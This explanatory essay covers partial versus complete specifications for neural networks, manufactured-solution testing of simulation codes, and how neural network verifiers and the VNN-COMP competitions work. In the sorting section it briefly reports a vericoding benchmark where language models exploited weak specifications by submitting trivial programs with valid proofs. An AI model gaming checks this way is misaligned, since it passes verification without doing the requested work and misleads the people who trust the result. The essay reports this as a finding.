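# Robustness, monotonicity and invariance as partial specifications of neural networks

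## What is a partial specification?

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. It is complete if only the intended behaviour satisfies it, and partial if other behaviours satisfy it as well. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the history of proving that programs meet their specifications back to 1949, when Alan Turing showed that a routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the factorial of its input. That specification is complete because it determines the routine's output for every input. Most proofs about neural networks establish only a partial specification, for example that a slight change in the brightness of one photograph never changes the label the network gives it.

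### A network as a function

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant together, and applies a simple function to the sum. One common choice replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. A training procedure adjusts them in small steps until the outputs fit a collection of examples.

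A neural network's parameters completely determine the function it computes, but a reader can learn very little about the function from them. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two tiny networks, each with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. In the first, every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and the network returns exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for the inputs 4 and 9. These outputs are close to the maximum but not equal to it, and someone who saw only the weights could not tell what the network was for.

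A lender might use a network f to score the risk that an applicant will default on a loan. The inputs are the applicant's yearly income i, total debt d, and a list p of past payments, each recorded with its date and how many days late it arrived. The output f(i, d, p) is a score between 0 and 1. The lender labels an applicant "high risk" if the score is 0.5 or more and "low risk" otherwise. Once trained, f is a definite function that always gives the same applicant the same score, but the lender has no correct function to compare it with.

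### Complete and partial: the case of sorting

Programmers usually write a specification in two parts: a precondition P, which describes the permitted inputs, and a postcondition Q, which describes the acceptable outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the version for networks in one line:

for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))

For ordinary programs, Q may refer to the input as well as the output. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, call a postcondition full if it is true of every output of a correct program and false of every wrong output. A partial postcondition is true of every correct output but also of some wrong ones. It is therefore a necessary condition of correctness. A program that violates it has a fault, but one that satisfies it may still be wrong.

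Suppose a program must take a list of numbers and return the same numbers in increasing order. The requirement that the output be in order is only a partial specification of this task. Every correct sorting program meets it, but so does a program that ignores its input and always returns 1, 2, 3. A program that always returns the empty list also meets it, since an empty list has no elements out of order. Specifications that are too weak also occur in automatic programming. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs together with machine-checked proofs that the programs met given specifications. A handful of the specifications admitted trivial solutions, and in some of these cases the models supplied a trivial program and proved it correct. The researchers inspected a sample of the successful programs by hand and judged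 roughly 9% of the specifications too weak.

Sorting also requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with every number occurring as often as before. This condition alone doesn't specify sorting either, because a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. Together with the requirement that the output be in order, it determines the output for every input. These two conditions are the usual specification of sorting, for instance in *Loop invariants* (2012), and Bollig writes them as a formula for a network that sorts.

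The proof that they suffice is short, and *Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) gives it in full. Take two lists that are both in order and both rearrangements of the same input. Each must begin with the smallest element of the input, so their first elements agree. Strike that element from both. What remains is a pair of shorter lists, again in order and again rearrangements of each other, to which the same argument applies, and so on until nothing is left. The two lists are equal, and every input has exactly one acceptable output. (The argument relies on numbers having no identity beyond their value. If a program sorts customer records by surname, two customers called Smith may come out in either order, and a firm that cares which comes first needs a third condition.)

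*SpecAgent* (2026), a system in which a language model writes formal specifications for existing programs, turns this reasoning into an automatic check. The check takes two calls of a function on the same input, assumes only that each satisfies the postcondition, and tries to prove that the two outputs are equal. A proof shows that the postcondition allows only one output for each input, while failure to find one is evidence that the postcondition is too weak.

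Such a check does not show whether the specification fixes the right output. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader will expect 1, 2, 3, 4. Another will expect 1, 3, 4, thinking that a number that occurs twice should be removed altogether. Either reading can have a complete specification, and only the person who made the request can say which is correct. Completeness is thus relative to somebody's intention, and people misjudge it. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had rated "strong". It allowed an element in the result only if it appeared in both lists, and allowed no element to appear in the result twice. An empty result always satisfies these requirements. Replacing "only if" with "if and only if" fixed this by requiring every shared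 element to appear in the result.

Partial specifications can miss many bugs that more complete ones expose. *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (2012) compared two versions of EiffelBase, a software library, with identical code. One version had the simple, partial conditions that its programmers had written, and the other had nearly complete ones. Random testing found twice as many bugs with the nearly complete conditions, and the simple conditions would have exposed none of the additional bugs. But the simple conditions still found half of the bugs with much less effort, which is a fair argument for writing partial specifications even where complete ones are possible.

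### Robustness, monotonicity and invariance

A complete specification of the loan network would state the correct score for every possible applicant. The lender cannot write one, but can state several properties that any sensible score should satisfy.

The most studied of these is local robustness. Choose one applicant x₀ and a small distance ε. Local robustness is the property that every applicant within that distance receives the same label as x₀:

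label(x′) = label(x₀) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a distance between applicants, such as the largest difference in any single entry after the lender has put all entries on a common scale. The formula might mean that a difference of 100 dollars in income or debt never moves this applicant from low risk to high risk. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) give essentially this definition in *The CAISAR Platform* and observe that research on verifying learned models still centres on it.

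Monotonicity concerns the direction in which the score moves. Two applicants who differ only in their debt should not receive scores in the wrong order:

f(i, d′, p) ≥ f(i, d, p) whenever d′ ≥ d

This is a global property because it covers all incomes, debts and payment histories, not only those close to one chosen applicant's. A lender would probably want the opposite condition for income, so that more income, with everything else fixed, should never raise the score. Albarghouthi gives the example of a house-price model whose estimate should not fall as the floor area grows.

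Invariance is the property that some change to the input makes no difference to the output. Each entry in the payment list carries its own date, so the order in which a clerk typed the entries holds no information about the applicant. If π stands for any reordering of the list, the requirement is

f(i, d, π(p)) = f(i, d, p) for every π

Fairness requirements can have the same form. In Bollig's version, two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender or ethnicity must receive the same decision.

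All three formulas compare the network's answers with one another. The applicant's true risk appears in none of them.

### What a constant function satisfies

A function that returns 0.3 for everybody meets every requirement in the previous section, even though it ignores the applicant. Its label is always "low risk", so it is locally robust at every applicant and for every ε. It is monotone in both debt and income because 0.3 ≥ 0.3, and it is invariant because reordering the payments doesn't change its output.

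Requiring monotonicity with a strict inequality, so that more debt always means a higher score, excludes constant functions. Albarghouthi notes that a user may want this requirement. But a function that computes the score from debt alone, rising smoothly from 0 towards 1, still satisfies it. That function is also invariant under reordering, and it is locally robust at any applicant whose debt is not close to the cut-off. It ignores the applicant's income and payment history.

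Requiring robustness everywhere, instead of at chosen applicants, would force a classifier to give every applicant the same label. Suppose applicants whose incomes differ by at most 100 dollars must share a label. Someone who earns 20,000 dollars then shares a label with someone who earns 20,100, who shares it with someone who earns 20,200, and after 600 such steps the chain reaches 80,000. A similar chain links any two applicants, so they must all have one label. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) makes this argument for classifiers in general. Overlapping small regions cover the whole input space, so the requirement permits only one output value. A classifier that uses more than one label must have a boundary between labels, and it is not robust on that boundary. Global robustness is therefore not even a necessary condition of correctness, since every useful classifier violates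 it. For this reason, researchers usually check robustness at a limited sample of inputs.

### Attaching a correct label

The formula for local robustness changes character if its right-hand side comes from outside the network. Suppose an experienced loan officer has examined applicant x₀, and the correct label is "high risk". The lender can then require

label(x′) = "high risk" for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε

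The function that always returns 0.3 now fails. A function that always returns 0.9 passes until the lender adds an applicant whose correct label is "low risk". Two applicants with different labels rule out every constant function.

Albarghouthi states robustness in two ways. The first requires a network to label every slightly brighter or darker version of a picture "dog", and the second requires it to give those versions the same label as the original, whatever that label is. The two differ most when the network is wrong. If it labels a sound applicant "high risk", a proof of the second property shows only that it will make the same mistake about similar applicants. The first property is false in that case, so trying to prove it exposes the error.

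The labelled formula requires somebody to know the correct label, whereas anyone can check the unlabelled formula without knowing anything about the applicant. Each label also constrains the function only within ε of the labelled applicant, so a function can meet both requirements by giving the right answers in the small regions around the two labelled applicants and calling everybody else high risk.

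### Why researchers settled for such properties

Neural networks are most useful for tasks that nobody can define. Turing could check his routine against the mathematical definition of the factorial. Albarghouthi argues that no such definition exists for recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi, which is why we use learned networks for these tasks. Bollig similarly argues that anyone who could write down when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a network to tell dogs from cats.

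A complete specification of pedestrian detection, which matters for driverless cars, would have to cover people at any distance and angle, in any pose, and partly hidden behind other objects. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* accepts that such a specification is out of reach and recommends that researchers look for necessary conditions instead. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the safety standard for software in cars, gives one such condition, that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. A car could use that rule to discard some false alarms, but most things under nine feet are not pedestrians. A more detailed rule, that a pedestrian has legs, a torso and a head, would require definitions of those parts, and nobody has defined a leg in terms of pixels either. The same study concludes that rules can capture such categories only in part, and that examples must supply the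 rest.

A lender scoring loan applications is in much the same position, even though this is not a perception task and the inputs have plain meanings. The lender has records of which past borrowers repaid, but no formula for the correct risk of a new applicant.

Robustness is also attractive because it requires hardly any knowledge of the task. The same formula works for a malware detector or a reader of handwritten digits once the user has chosen some inputs, a distance and a value for ε. Alberti and colleagues explain that the field prefers local robustness because it remains well defined for images and text, where a functional specification is often impractical or impossible. More specific properties require somebody who understands the application, and even an expert may overlook cases. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think specifying properties is harder than verifying them.

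Two weak conditions are enough to define sorting. When nobody can write down a network's intended function, could a longer list of necessary conditions likewise rule out all unacceptable behaviour? Such a list could then be used to check the network, as an equation is used to check a physical simulation. If no list could rule out all unacceptable behaviour, how wide a range of behaviour would each condition still allow?

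## What does an equation let simulation builders check?

Engineers who simulate heat in a wall or air around a wing start from a differential equation, which relates an unknown quantity to its rates of change. Most such equations have no known formula for their solution, so a program computes approximate values at a finite set of points called a grid. This step, known as discretisation, introduces an error that should shrink as the points move closer together.

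Take a thin rod that runs from x = 0 to x = 1, with both ends at temperature zero and a heat source f(x) along its length. In suitable units, the steady temperature u satisfies

−u″(x) = f(x), with u(0) = u(1) = 0

where u″, the second derivative, measures how sharply the temperature curve bends. For each source there is only one solution. The difference between two solutions would have a second derivative of zero, which makes it a straight line, and a straight line that is zero at both ends is zero everywhere. The equation and its end conditions are therefore a complete specification, as the two conditions on sorting were.

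### Code verification, error estimation and validation

A simulation of the rod may give a wrong temperature because the program has a bug, the grid is too coarse, or the equation describes the rod badly. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, assigns a separate activity to each problem. Code verification checks that the program solves its stated equations correctly, by comparing its output with a known exact solution. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular run where the exact solution is unknown. Validation compares the output with physical measurements.

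William Oberkampf and Christopher Roy make the same distinctions in a widely used textbook. Kadowaki (2022) explains in *Challenges in the Epistemology of Large-Scale Simulation* that they distinguish a conceptual model, which consists of the equations and the assumptions behind them, from a computational model, which is the discretised version on the computer. Verification checks whether these two models match, without comparing either to the world.

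Roache recommends doing the three activities in the order above. A team that goes straight to validation may find that a faulty program agrees with an experiment. The team has then validated the published equations plus an unknown mistake, and another team that programs the equations correctly will get different results. Roache reports that this has happened with turbulence models, where codes that supposedly contain the same model disagree, partly because of coding errors and partly because of incomplete documentation.

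### The order-of-accuracy test

Suppose the heat source is f(x) = π² sin(πx). The exact temperature is then u(x) = sin(πx), as anyone can confirm by differentiating twice. The central-difference scheme divides the rod into intervals of width h and replaces the second derivative at each grid point with a combination of three neighbouring values:

−[u(x−h) − 2u(x) + u(x+h)] / h² = π² sin(πx)

Each interior point supplies one such equation, and the computer solves them all together. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point from its derivatives there, shows that the bracket divided by h² equals u″ plus a term proportional to h², plus much smaller terms. Halving h should therefore divide the error by about four. More generally, the error E of a scheme of order p behaves on fine grids like

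E ≈ C hᵖ

for some constant C. The tester runs the program on two or more grids, measures E on each, and calculates p from the ratio. For a correct program the largest error along the rod is 0.0083 at a spacing of 0.1 and 0.0021 at 0.05. The ratio is 4.01, which gives an order of 2.0, as it should.

Two small coding mistakes produce quite different errors:

| Spacing | Correct program | Source read one grid point too far to the right | π² typed as 9.8 |
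|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0083 | 0.0917 | 0.0012 |
| 0.05 | 0.0021 | 0.0397 | 0.0050 |
| 0.025 | 0.0005 | 0.0182 | 0.0065 |

With the misread source, the error still shrinks, but by factors of 2.3 and 2.2, approaching the factor of 2 expected from a first-order scheme. On a very fine grid the temperature curve would look right, and the mistake would show only in the rate.

The mistyped constant is more misleading, because at a spacing of 0.1 it makes the faulty program more accurate than the correct one. The wrong constant lowers the curve while the discretisation error raises it. Someone who tested only on that grid would prefer the faulty program. As the grid gets finer, the discretisation error shrinks, and the total error rises towards 0.0071 instead of falling to zero.

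The same numbers show how solution verification works. The correct program computes a temperature of 1.0083 at the middle of the rod on the coarse grid and 1.0021 on the finer one. If the coarse error is four times the fine error, the difference of 0.0062 must be three times the fine error, which is therefore about 0.0021. This estimate is right, and it doesn't use the exact solution. But it assumes that the program is second-order, which code verification has to establish first.

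### Manufactured solutions

The source π² sin(πx) was convenient because its solution is a simple formula. The method of manufactured solutions produces such cases for almost any equation. The tester picks a function, substitutes it into the equation, and calculates the source term that makes it an exact solution. The tester then adds that source to the program and runs the program on finer and finer grids.

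Roache demonstrates the method on the Burgers equation, a simplified model of a moving fluid with velocity u:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − α ∂²u/∂x² = 0

The tester might choose U = A + sin(B), where B = x − Ct and A and C are constants. This function does not solve the equation. Substituting it into the left-hand side leaves

Q = −C cos(B) + [A + sin(B)] cos(B) + α sin(B)

and if Q replaces the zero on the right, U is an exact solution. Its values at the start and at the edges of the region supply the initial and boundary conditions. The same U can test a program for a different equation, with a new Q. It need not resemble anything in nature, since code verification is a purely mathematical exercise.

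The chosen function has to exercise every term in the equation. Roache criticises early claims for the accuracy of commercial fluid-flow codes because they rested on flows too simple to exercise the terms for a fluid carrying itself along. Similarly, a function of the form F₁(t) + F₂(x) + F₃(y) cannot reveal a mistake in a term containing the mixed derivative ∂²u/∂x∂y, because that derivative is zero however complicated the three parts are.

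The test is very sensitive when the function is suitable. In some problems, a first-order formula at a single boundary point reduces the whole solution to first order, even though it barely changes the size of the error. In the 1980s, Roache and his colleague Stanly Steinberg used the method on about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran that they could not have checked by reading.

The best evidence that the method of manufactured solutions finds real mistakes is a blind study in Salari and Knupp's *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000). Patrick Knupp planted errors in a fluid-dynamics code that Kambiz Salari had written and already verified, and Salari then tested the altered versions. There were 21 cases, including one with no mistake. According to Roache, Salari detected all ten mistakes that would affect accuracy. He missed several others, as both had expected, because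 they did not alter the order of accuracy. For example, a mistake that only slows a program leaves its answers unchanged.

### What the equation supplies

Someone testing the rod program can invent a temperature curve and work out the source that produces it. That source is then a test input, and the curve is its correct output. The tester can create any number of such inputs, including ones far from any measured case. The lender in the previous section can look up what happened to past borrowers, but cannot invent an applicant and know the correct risk.

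The equation also rules out trivial programs. A program that returns zero temperature for every source satisfies the necessary condition that doubling the source doubles the temperature, just as a constant score satisfied robustness, monotonicity and invariance. But the zero-temperature program fails any manufactured test with a nonzero solution.

The theory also predicts how fast the error should shrink as the grid is refined. Someone who only compares two curves has to decide how close is close enough, whereas an observed order of 1 for a second-order scheme calls for an explanation. The cause may be a coding mistake or a flaw in the analysis that predicted second order. The tester can often narrow it down by choosing functions for which particular terms vanish, or by changing one boundary condition at a time. Roache cites a study in which a user of the method found mistakes in a radiation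 transport code's input routines and its treatment of boundary data.

### Where the tests stop

Each test uses one source and a few grids. A correct program must pass, but a program that passes may still go wrong for a source or setting that nobody tried. Large codes have many settings that interact. Roache imagines 100 combinations and argues that a single manufactured solution could replace ten simpler benchmark problems for each, which would cut the work from 1,000 grid studies to 100. Roache advises users not to assume that a commercial code has undergone those 100 studies.

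Roache nevertheless holds that code verification can be finished, much as a proof of the quadratic formula is finished. For a given set of options, a code either is or is not second-order accurate. Roache thinks that whether a successful test counts as proof depends on the standards of the community concerned, and prefers to call it a "convincing demonstration".

Kadowaki is less satisfied, because testers normally choose smooth functions, while many simulations are built to study shock waves, sharp cut-offs and other abrupt changes. Adding a source term also changes the equation, and a small error in the altered problem does not guarantee a small error in the original one. This second worry is slight for the rod, because the Taylor argument covers every sufficiently smooth source, but more serious for a nonlinear equation whose solutions contain shocks. Roache points to extensions that handle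 discontinuities. Kadowaki replies that the most general one becomes unmanageable for turbulent mixing, because its grid must follow each discontinuity and the tester must therefore know in advance where the discontinuities lie.

Testing in astrophysics supports some of this caution. Kadowaki surveyed six galaxy-formation simulation codes released between 2000 and 2015. Their developers tested them on a growing collection of standard problems, such as blast waves and colliding flows, and added some problems only after other researchers reported a new kind of error. Few problems in which matter moves under its own gravity have exact solutions, so for these the developers used more realistic scenarios without a strict numerical standard.

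### Can anyone verify a model of nature?

Even an exact solution describes the world incorrectly if the equation is wrong. The rod equation assumes that heat flows equally easily everywhere along the rod, so refining the grid would not reveal a flaw in the metal.

In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. They use "verify" to mean showing that a statement is true, which is possible only in a closed system such as mathematics, where the symbols have fixed meanings. A groundwater model depends on the porosity of rock that nobody has fully surveyed, and it averages over details smaller than its grid. If its predictions fail, the fault may lie in the main theory or in any of these additional assumptions.

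A successful test is no more decisive than a failed one. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of someone who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. Finding that person at home does not show that it is raining, because they may have stayed in for another reason. Likewise, different models may fit the same measurements, and two faulty assumptions may cancel each other out, as the mistyped constant and the coarse grid nearly did for the rod. Modellers often adjust a model to fit half of their data and then "verify" it against the other half. Oreskes and colleagues object that the second comparison usually leads to further adjustment, which makes it part of the fitting.

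Their argument also applies to exact solutions. They write that agreement between a program and a formula shows nothing about whether either matches material reality, and that it covers only the range in which the formula is available. They would call the comparison "bench-marking". The first point is correct, and Roache makes it too. The second applies less to manufactured solutions, because a tester can construct them far outside the range of the traditional formulas. It still applies where the method cannot handle the abrupt features of the real problem.

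Much of the remaining disagreement is about wording and how it affects policy. Oreskes and colleagues accept that the mathematical components of a model may be verifiable, and that numerous and varied successful predictions make a model more probable. But they fear that officials will take "verified" to mean "true" when a model concerns the safety of a nuclear waste site. Roache fears that philosophical doubts will be misused to stop such projects. He says philosophers may be right that nobody can prove Newton's laws, but that would be a poor reason to cancel a waste project whose models rely on them. Both fears seem reasonable, and neither undermines code verification in the narrow sense of checking a program against its equations.

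### Do verification and validation separate in practice?

Eric Winsberg, a philosopher of science, doubts that the builders of complex simulations can keep the two activities apart, an argument set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). Modellers usually compromise between the equations they believe describe the world best and those a computer can handle. Sometimes they choose equations so that discretisation errors cancel. The grid of a climate model is too coarse to represent individual clouds, so its builders substitute a simplified formula whose parameters may have no direct physical meaning. They then adjust both the equations and the numerical method until the results look right. A tester may therefore have no fixed set of equations to check the code against.

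Pronskikh (2019), a researcher at the particle-physics laboratory Fermilab, responds in *Computer Modeling and Simulation* with a method that keeps the two apart. It separates models of elementary processes, such as the collision of one particle with a nucleus, from models of the larger systems that contain them, such as the heating of a whole accelerator component by huge numbers of collisions. The builder first verifies the elementary model, using exact solutions where they exist, and validates it against its own measurements. The builder then embeds it in the larger model and validates the larger model against different measurements. If the larger model disagrees with the data, the builder may adjust only the larger model's own parameters, not the elementary model.

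Without the restriction, builders might well improve the prediction for one component by altering the nuclear model, but the altered model would probably fail for another material or another kind of particle. Pronskikh concedes that parameters chosen separately may not give the best fit to all the available data, and that separation is not always feasible.

The proposal works only if builders can hold one part of a model fixed while they change another. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2018) argues that tuning and makeshift repairs gradually destroy this independence, and that some of both is inevitable in complex models. Jebeile and Ardourel are more hopeful in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism* (2019). They expect formal methods, meaning mathematical checks of software, to make separation possible. Kadowaki notes that their main example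 checks only that a mesh of triangles is consistent, for instance that no edges cross. It does not show that a program solves an equation accurately on that mesh.

Kadowaki also points out that Winsberg's claim and the usual advice to modellers could both be correct, since Winsberg's claim is about what builders can do and the advice is about what they ought to do. If both were correct, some complex simulations would have no sound justification. Kadowaki avoids that conclusion by rejecting the advice as too strict, arguing that developers of galaxy codes make progress by using numerical tests and physical knowledge to support each other. Pronskikh's rule still helps builders who can follow it, because they have fewer places to look for the fault when a prediction fails.

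## What does a neural network verifier prove?

Unlike a test of a simulation program, a neural network verifier covers infinitely many inputs at once, but it checks only one stated property. The precondition defines a set X of inputs, and the verifier tries to prove that the postcondition holds for every input in X.

### Queries and counterexamples

Researchers call each such problem a query. The set X is usually a box, which sets a minimum and a maximum for each input, and the output condition usually consists of inequalities. The lender might ask whether f(x) < 0.5 for every x in the box of applicants whose income and debt are each within 100 dollars of a particular applicant's.

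As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, verifiers search for a counterexample, an input x in X whose output violates the condition. If the verifier finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on x. If it proves that no counterexample exists, the property holds for every input in X. If it runs out of time or memory first, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

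A classifier with ten labels is not locally robust if any of the nine other labels scores at least as high as the original one somewhere in the box, so a proof has to rule out all nine. Many tools start by quickly searching for a counterexample, either by sampling inputs or by adjusting an input step by step to bring the output closer to a violation. A proof is harder because no finite number of runs can cover every input in the box.

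### Interval bounds

A small network shows how a proof works. Its two hidden units use the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, known as ReLU (short for rectified linear unit):

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The task is to prove that y ≥ 0.5.

The method that takes the least computation tracks the range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.2. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. ReLU leaves the first range unchanged and turns the second into 0 to 0.4. The output is therefore at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

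This bound is true but too weak to prove the property. The sum equals 0.6 only when x₁ is 0.3, and the difference equals 0.4 only when x₁ is 0.7. Interval bounds ignore that both units receive the same x₁, so they combine two extremes that cannot occur together.

The looseness grows quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin took networks that classify handwritten digits and replaced a more precise method with intervals in some hidden layers. The final bounds changed by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 units, and by up to 792 in one with six.

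### Linear bounds

The more precise method, called CROWN, keeps each bound as a formula in the original inputs for as long as possible. ReLU gets in the way because its graph has a corner at zero. If a unit's input z can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, the method encloses the graph between two straight lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The slope λ of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes to tighten the final bound.

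In the example, the first unit always receives a positive number, so it simply returns x₁ + x₂. The second receives z = x₁ − x₂, with l = −0.2 and u = 0.4, so its output is at most (2/3)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2). Subtracting this from x₁ + x₂ gives

y ≥ x₁/3 + 5x₂/3 − 2/15

Both inputs have positive coefficients, so the right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = 0.3, where it is about 0.467. This is much better than 0.2 but short of 0.5. Adjusting λ cannot help, because the calculation used only the upper line.

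### Branch and bound

The remaining error comes from not knowing whether x₁ − x₂ is positive or negative. The verifier can treat the two cases separately:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit returns x₁ − x₂, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.6.
- If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second unit returns zero, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.6.

Every input in the box falls under one of the cases, so the property is true. The bound of 0.6 is the best possible, since y equals 0.6 at x₁ = x₂ = 0.3.

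The split works here because the formulas are written in terms of x₁ and x₂. With intervals alone, the lower bound in the first case would still be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A verifier that uses intervals can divide the input box instead. Halving the range of x₁ raises the bound to 0.4, and dividing it into four equal parts raises it to 0.5, which is just enough.

The general procedure is called branch and bound, which *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) describes as a loop. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole box. If these don't settle the query, it splits the box or fixes the sign of one unit's input, then repeats the process on each part until it has proved the property for all of them or found a counterexample.

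The number of parts can double with every round of splits. Zhou and colleagues slow this growth by using each split to shrink the box. In the second case above, x₁ can't exceed x₂, which can't exceed 0.5, so the verifier can lower the upper limit of x₁ from 0.7 to 0.5 before it computes anything else. On one controller-stability benchmark, this technique removed up to 96% of the subproblems.

### Why the exact problem is hard

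Deciding such queries exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a result that Vorobyov and Ilyushin trace to the 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

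Fixing the sign of every unit's input makes the network linear, and a computer can quickly search a linear network for a counterexample. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with only 300 units.

Verification is NP-hard because networks of ReLU units can represent any logic puzzle of the type known as 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. Let inputs A, B and C stand for statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression ReLU(1 − A − B − C) is 0 if at least one statement is true and 1 if all three are false. For an input x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so a query can rule out values in between. A verifier that answered every query quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

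This is the worst case. Over a small box, many units behave like the first one in the example and never change sign, so they need no split. Difficulty therefore depends on the size of the box, the network's training and the way the network represents its function, as well as on the number of units. For example, the tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with more sign-changing units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

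Interval and linear bounds without splitting are sound, meaning that everything they report as proved is true, but they often give no answer. Branch and bound can always reach an answer given enough time, so researchers call it complete. Completeness is a property of the verifier, not the specification, and a complete verifier can spend days checking a very partial specification.

### What the competition asks

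The best record of what verifiers can do is the results of VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Its organisers run all the verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets no points if it runs out of time.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 benchmarks, each a set of related queries. It describes the properties for 22 of them, which fall into the groups below. "Inputs" means the number of separate input values.

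| Kind of property | Benchmarks | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | 10 | 4,000 to 138 million | 30 to 150,528 |
| Output limits over ranges of inputs | 4 | 4,000 to 68 million | 4 to 402 |
| Monotonicity, mixed with other properties | 2 | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 800 |
| Stability or safety of a controller | 2 | 275 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| Synthetic tests of the verifiers | 4 | 100 to 67 million | 2 to 12,000 |
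| No description | 3 | 100,000 to 1.8 million | 2 to 1.2 million |

Local robustness is the largest group of benchmarks. Seven of these concern ordinary image recognition, and the others cover objects seen by a moving camera, sheared handwritten digits and short texts. The networks in the four benchmarks about output limits include some that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, some that predict settings for a power grid, and one that steers a taxiing aircraft. The steering network's output must stay close to that of a simpler linear controller.

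No benchmark in 2025 dealt with monotonicity alone. One of the two mixed benchmarks contains networks for database and video-streaming software, where a larger input should produce a larger output. The other, from Collins Aerospace, involves estimating how long an aircraft component will last. Its monotonicity queries shift measurements by 5% to 20% from one recorded case, so they are local, unlike the lender's requirement that more debt never lowers any applicant's risk score.

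The control benchmarks require more. In one of them, cersyve, a property must hold at every state within the limits of a control task. For example, a system that starts in a safe region must stay there. The synthetic tests provide no information about any application. One of them uses 100 logic puzzles with known answers, translated into networks as described above, to catch faulty verifiers.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

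Seven tools competed to the end in 2025. α,β-CROWN won, answering 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the main track, or 95%. It combines adjustable linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Verifiers have also become much faster. The collision-avoidance queries originally took from seconds to days each, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds each.

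The 95% figure is hard to interpret, however, because it depends on which queries people submitted. A single benchmark about short texts supplied 1,080 of them, and α,β-CROWN answered every one. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, it answered only 129 of 200. But that benchmark excluded photographs that simple linear bounds could handle, so the tool would answer a larger share of a random selection.

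Many of the answers were counterexamples. Of the 2,575 queries that α,β-CROWN settled, 1,493 ended in a proof and 1,082 in a refutation. In the benchmark of short texts, the network has to recognise, for example, that a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The researchers rephrased each sentence in several ways, converted the versions into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. The networks gave a wrong label somewhere in 647 of the 1,080 boxes, even though their training had aimed at robustness on such boxes. (A point in the box need not correspond to any sentence that a person could write.)

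The competition grew in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 queries in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won again, answering 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track queries, including 1,982 proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

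SuperSimple, which came ninth, may be the most informative entry. It looks for a counterexample, tries linear bounds, and stops if neither works. It answered 1,551 queries, or 46% of the main track, although it also gave 14 wrong answers. Nearly half of the queries therefore needed no branching, and the stronger tools' advantage comes from the rest.

### Statements about several runs or networks

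Participants write their queries in a shared language called VNN-LIB. In its first version, a query could describe only one run of one network, with one list of inputs and one list of outputs. Local robustness fits this format because the label of the central input is already known, so the verifier only has to vary the other input. Monotonicity over a whole input space doesn't fit because it compares two runs, neither of which has a fixed input.

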